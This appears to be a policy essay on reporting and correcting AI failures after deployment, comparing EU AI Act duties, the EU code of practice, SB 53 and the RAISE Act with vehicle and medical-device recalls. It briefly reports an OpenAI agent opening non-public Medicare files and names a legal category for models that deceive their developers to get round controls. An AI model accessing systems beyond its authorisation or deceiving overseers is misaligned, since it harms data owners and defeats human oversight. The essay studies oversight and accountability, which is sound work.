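The duties in Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, in Osborne Clarke's text, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same date and describes the change as bringing the duties forward for AI in products such as toys and lifts. Published dates for these duties differ because most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028.

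The two articles may apply to almost no systems yet. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in one of the postponed sections, and Article 111(2) exempts systems released before those sections apply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that releases a recruitment tool in January 2027 would therefore owe no incident reports unless it significantly changed the tool's design after 2 December 2027 or had intended the tool for public authorities, which must have compliant systems by August 2030. A court might read these articles differently. A lawmaker elsewhere could avoid the problem by applying the reporting duty to every system in service, since old systems are the most likely to have missed updates.

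The AI Act also relies on deployers to report problems. Article 26 will require them to monitor a high-risk system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and report a serious incident immediately to the provider and then to the authorities. That article is one of those postponed, so deployers do not yet have to tell providers about the incidents that providers should report.

It can also be hard to decide when the provider knew. Article 73 normally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, but an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI system led to it. A company could therefore argue that it was unaware until it had finished investigating. For deaths, the Act requires a report as soon as the provider suspects a link, and lawmakers could usefully extend that rule to other serious harm.

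While it investigates, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This could delay urgent repairs like OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's system prompt. But the Act allows an incomplete first report, so a provider can save the old weights, prompts, filters and logs, send a short notice, and make the repair the same evening.

### Reporting by the largest developers

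The EU's code of practice covers developers of general-purpose models, which underlie many of these systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign its safety chapter agree to look for serious incidents in police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases, as well as in their own monitoring. They must also give users and deployers a way to report incidents. After the first report, they send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The final report includes the inputs and outputs that contributed to the harm and the safeguards that failed.

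act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that harm to health can be mental as well as physical. If the model behind Lena's companion app posed systemic risk, its developer would therefore have 15 days to report her psychosis once it reasonably suspected that its model had played a part. The Cologne company that made the app would probably owe no report under Article 73, because companion apps that work by text are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

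California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* lists four kinds of incident that must be reported within 15 days, three of which involve injury or a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The table also includes the American rule on vehicle defects for comparison.

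| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the rules; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Each member state decides, but 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, where the EU's AI Office supervises |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
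| California SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US vehicle defect rules | A safety defect, once the manufacturer has determined that one exists | 5 working days | About $28,000 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series |

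The Act's list of violations and fines omits Article 73, so member states decide the penalty for reporting late under that article. The maker of a recruitment tool might therefore face a much smaller fine in one country than in another for the same delay.

### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The government heard 72 to 101 days after the incident and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on the exact dates.

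The EU code provides the strongest case that OpenAI had to give notice sooner. OpenAI has signed the code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August, it would have owed a report by 5 September. However, OpenAI could argue that opening the files was not serious enough to count, or that the code did not cover the model if the company had not yet released it in Europe. The report would also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the code's deadlines would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

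The other laws would have done less. Article 73 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems and incidents inside the EU. SB 53 would probably not apply unless the agent had injured someone, or had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. If it had applied, OpenAI would have met the 15-day limit only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August. OpenAI would have missed the RAISE Act's 72-hour limit if it learned of the access on any date in August, but the Act was not yet in force and its definition of an incident is similar to SB 53's. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules took effect the day after OpenAI told Australia, and they concern flaws in a manufacturer's own products.

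Australia's privacy law requires organisations to notify the regulator and the people affected about data breaches likely to cause serious harm. It allows up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. The duty to notify generally falls on whoever holds the data, and the holder may not know that an outsider's AI agent has read it.

A rule for AI agents should therefore require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system directly, perhaps within 72 hours. It should also require monitoring that would catch unauthorised access. Every deadline in the table starts when the company finds out or makes a decision, so no reporting deadline would have shortened the month or more that the access went unnoticed.

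### The power to order a fix or withdrawal

Article 20 of the AI Act will require a provider to act immediately if it has reason to believe that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes systems already with deployers out of service. Breaching Article 20 carries the same maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million. The article takes effect at the same time as the other postponed duties, so no authority can have used it yet.

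If an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, Article 82 will require the authority to make the company remove the risk. An authority could use this power when a new attack makes a compliant system dangerous.

One country's order can also extend to the others. If another member state objects within three months, or if the Commission doubts that the order is lawful, the Commission has six months to decide. If it upholds the order, every member state must restrict the system. This prevents a company from continuing to offer the system in another member state, but six months is a long time for a hosted model that anyone in Europe can reach.

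The Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose models under Article 93 since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer to reduce a Union-wide risk only after an evaluation has raised concerns. The article does not require such an evaluation for a request to withdraw a model, only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office can start with a structured dialogue, and the Commission can turn any promises the developer offers into binding commitments. By November 2026 the Commission had announced no order under the article.

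Regulators have forced changes to AI services under older laws. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It issued a similar order against ChatGPT the next month, and OpenAI restored the service in Italy about four weeks later after making changes. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. These orders relied on laws about personal data and unfair business practices, which could be hard to use against a model that, for example, gives dangerous medical advice but handles personal data lawfully.

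### How American vehicle recalls work

American vehicle law provides the most complete working model for correcting faults in AI already in use. Under this law, a recall may be a software update that the owner never notices. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the recall process, which has six steps.

1. **Detection.** Drivers send complaints, and since 2021 companies have had to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving.
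2. **Investigation.** NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and, if the evidence grows, a more detailed engineering analysis.
3. **Decision.** The manufacturer accepts that a safety defect exists, usually under pressure from NHTSA, which can order a recall if it refuses. The manufacturer then has five working days to file a report describing the defect, the vehicles and the events that led to the decision.
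4. **Remedy.** The manufacturer repairs the vehicles free of charge and writes to the owners, normally within 60 days.
5. **Tracking.** It sends NHTSA regular figures on how many vehicles it has repaired.
6. **Checking.** If failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

AI rules mostly don't require figures on how many copies of a system received a fix, or a later check on whether the fix worked. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires a provider to investigate and take corrective action after an incident, but it requires neither of these steps.

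### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The agency upgraded the inquiry in June 2022 and reviewed 956 crashes. It found 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

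Tesla disagreed with parts of the agency's analysis but filed a recall in December 2023 for more than 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature off the main highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla started sending the update over the internet that month, which made the repair faster, but the investigation before it had still taken 28 months.

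In April 2024 NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query. It had found crashes in cars that already had the update, and by early May it had counted 20 such crashes. It also questioned why owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could readily reverse it. The 20 crashes alone do not show that the update failed, since it might have prevented many others. To judge that, NHTSA would need to know how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on, and how often similar cars had crashed before the update.

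NHTSA had not published a conclusion by the end of 2025. By then it had opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, into reports that the company's more advanced driving software ran red lights and broke other traffic laws. In January 2026 Tesla stopped including the steering feature as standard on new cars in the United States.

The recall sets a useful precedent for AI because NHTSA treated weak protection against foreseeable misuse as a defect, even though every driver had instructions to stay alert. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a developer that relied on its terms of service to stop people using a chatbot for medical emergencies. NHTSA's doubts also suggest that a safety fix should stay on unless the regulator agrees that users may disable it.

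### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In September 2025 someone filmed a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta passing such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo taxis after the school year began. Five happened in November, after Waymo told the district that it had updated its software.

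Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles and reported that all had received the corrected software by 17 November. The district had asked it to stop operating near schools when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, arguing that its vehicles were safer than human drivers.

Violations continued after the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot order repairs, opened its own inquiry into more than 20 incidents in Austin. In one of them, the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Better software for recognising buses might not have prevented this, because a person made the decision. In early 2026 both agencies' inquiries were still open.

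Austin could check the fix quickly because the failure was common, with 19 violations in about 13 weeks, or roughly 1.5 a week. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of a week without violations would still be nearly one in four, but the chance of three such weeks in a row would be only about one in 80. The Christmas holidays would not count, since no school buses were running.

If failures occur independently at a steady rate, a period in which three would be expected has about a 5% chance of passing without any. If a failure used to happen three times a year, a regulator therefore needs a year without one to be reasonably confident that a fix has worked. If it happened once a decade, the regulator needs 30 years. Hosted models can be much easier to check. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations and handles 5 million a day, three failures would be expected in about an hour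 and a half, so a regulator could judge the fix the same day, provided someone can recognise the failures. For rare failures, the regulator has to recreate the dangerous conditions in tests.

Because the Austin cameras belonged to the school district, Waymo did not control the evidence of whether its fix had worked. An AI regulator could get similar evidence from hospitals, banks or deployers' complaint records.

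### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices have a longer record of problems with AI already in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

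Early recalls could mean that the makers tested too little before release, or that they found faults quickly once doctors began using the devices. The study also found that listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, but these companies may also have more users and more staff to find problems. A low number of recalls therefore does not prove that devices are safe.

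The FDA also collects reports of adverse events, which manufacturers generally have to file within 30 days of learning of a death or serious injury, or within five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 cases (about 25%) and that 148 reports (about 34%) had too little information to tell.

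Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports for a set of 823 devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. The other 800 or so are unlikely to have been free of problems. A doctor who misses a tumour after reading an AI program's advice may blame the scan, the patient's unusual anatomy or herself, and never report the program. The reporting form was also designed for events such as a pump stopping, so it has no natural place to record that a program has become less accurate for one group of patients.

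These findings suggest that an AI incident form should record the exact model version, its inputs and outputs, the connected tools and what the user decided. The developer could fill in most of these details automatically from its logs. The regulator should also compare the number of reports with the number of users, because the most widely used product could otherwise look the most dangerous.

For AI medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law. The EU's existing medical device rules still cover reports of deaths and injuries. This avoids duplicate reports, but reporting for medical AI then has the same weaknesses as reporting for other medical devices.

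### A comparison across three sets of rules

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of monitoring, reporting and repair in 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. They compared each incident from 2020 to 2026 with the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST.

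One study of AI incidents found no evidence of post-market monitoring in 77.1% of them, and no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of those to which it applied Article 73. Companies withdrew, suspended or recalled a system in 57.5% of cases, though mostly after harm and outside pressure. Only 24 incidents, or 5%, came to light through the organisation's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the rest.

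The numbers measure how much the public can see and are a poor measure of how many companies broke the law. The AI Act's reporting duty did not apply until August 2026, and many of the incidents happened years earlier or outside Europe. The coding also relied on automated keyword searches of published reports, so a company that monitored its system well but published nothing about it would appear to have failed. In 92.2% of the 219 incidents covered by data protection law, there was too little public information to judge either way.

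The paper's most striking result needs even more caution. Among incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the others. But the researchers used how an incident was detected as part of their compliance test, so an incident that a company found through its own monitoring would tend to pass almost by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the group is small, at 24 incidents, and that companies that find and fix a problem quietly may never appear in the database.

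The 5% figure is still useful to rule-makers because outsiders found most publicly known failures, even if companies find many more privately. A reporting system should therefore accept reports from anyone. Article 85 of the AI Act does this by letting any person or organisation complain to the national authority about a suspected breach.

### Why companies stay silent

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permit to run driverless taxis in California hurt the company far more, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year.

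An AI developer can decide whether to report an incident by comparing costs, as it can with upkeep. Suppose that reporting would cost $5 million in lost customers, and that the regulator would discover a hidden incident 20% of the time. With a maximum fine of $1 million, hiding the incident would cost the developer $200,000 on average, so it would stay silent. The fine would have to exceed $25 million to make reporting less expensive. A fine of 3% of turnover is high enough for a company with an annual turnover above about $830 million.

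Raising the chance of discovery also encourages companies to report, and it may be fairer than a huge fine. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A regulator could also make reporting less damaging to a company by keeping early reports confidential and publishing totals, so that the first company to report a new kind of attack does not look like the only one that suffered it.

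### Copies that an order cannot reach

If the European Commission asked a developer to recall an open-weight model under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the developer could do little more than take down the download page and publish a warning, because nobody keeps a register of who runs the model. In a car recall, the US regulator NHTSA can write to the registered owners, though many still never bring their cars in for repair.

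An order modelled on an airworthiness directive would do more, because it would also bind the companies that host or use the model. The regulator could identify the dangerous version by its hash. Any altered copy has a different hash, though, so the order would also have to cover versions derived from the original. The regulator could require companies to record which model theirs came from, and could test suspicious models by comparing their answers with the original's.

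When people run copies of a system privately, the remedy has to be applied outside the system itself. If an open-weight model turns out to be good at writing fraudulent messages, a regulator can ask banks to delay unusual payments and email providers to look for the messages, just as police warn the public about a new scam.

### When withdrawal hurts the users

In early 2023, under pressure from the Italian order, Replika's maker removed the app's ability to hold erotic conversations. Many users said it was as if a partner's personality had vanished overnight, and moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The company restored the feature in March for people who had joined before February.

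A regulator that ordered Lena's companion app withdrawn would face the same problem. Some users would be safer at once, but others might lose their main source of comfort without warning. Unless the danger is immediate, the company could first block conversations that encourage false suspicions, tell users the closing date, and give them contacts for human help. Staff could phone users whose conversations suggest they are at risk, if those users have agreed to be contacted.

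For other systems, the harm from withdrawal is easier to estimate. Suppose a program helps a hospital spot strokes on brain scans. It speeds up treatment for 200 patients a year, but a recent fault makes it wrongly clear 8 scans a year. Withdrawing it for three months would delay treatment for about 50 patients and prevent about 2 missed strokes. If the hospital had enough doctors to double-check every scan the program cleared, and they caught most of the errors, it could keep the faster treatment while the manufacturer repaired the program, which would be better than withdrawing it. If the hospital had too few doctors, the regulator would have to compare the harm from 50 delays with the harm from 2 missed strokes, and should ask the doctors who treat the patients before deciding.
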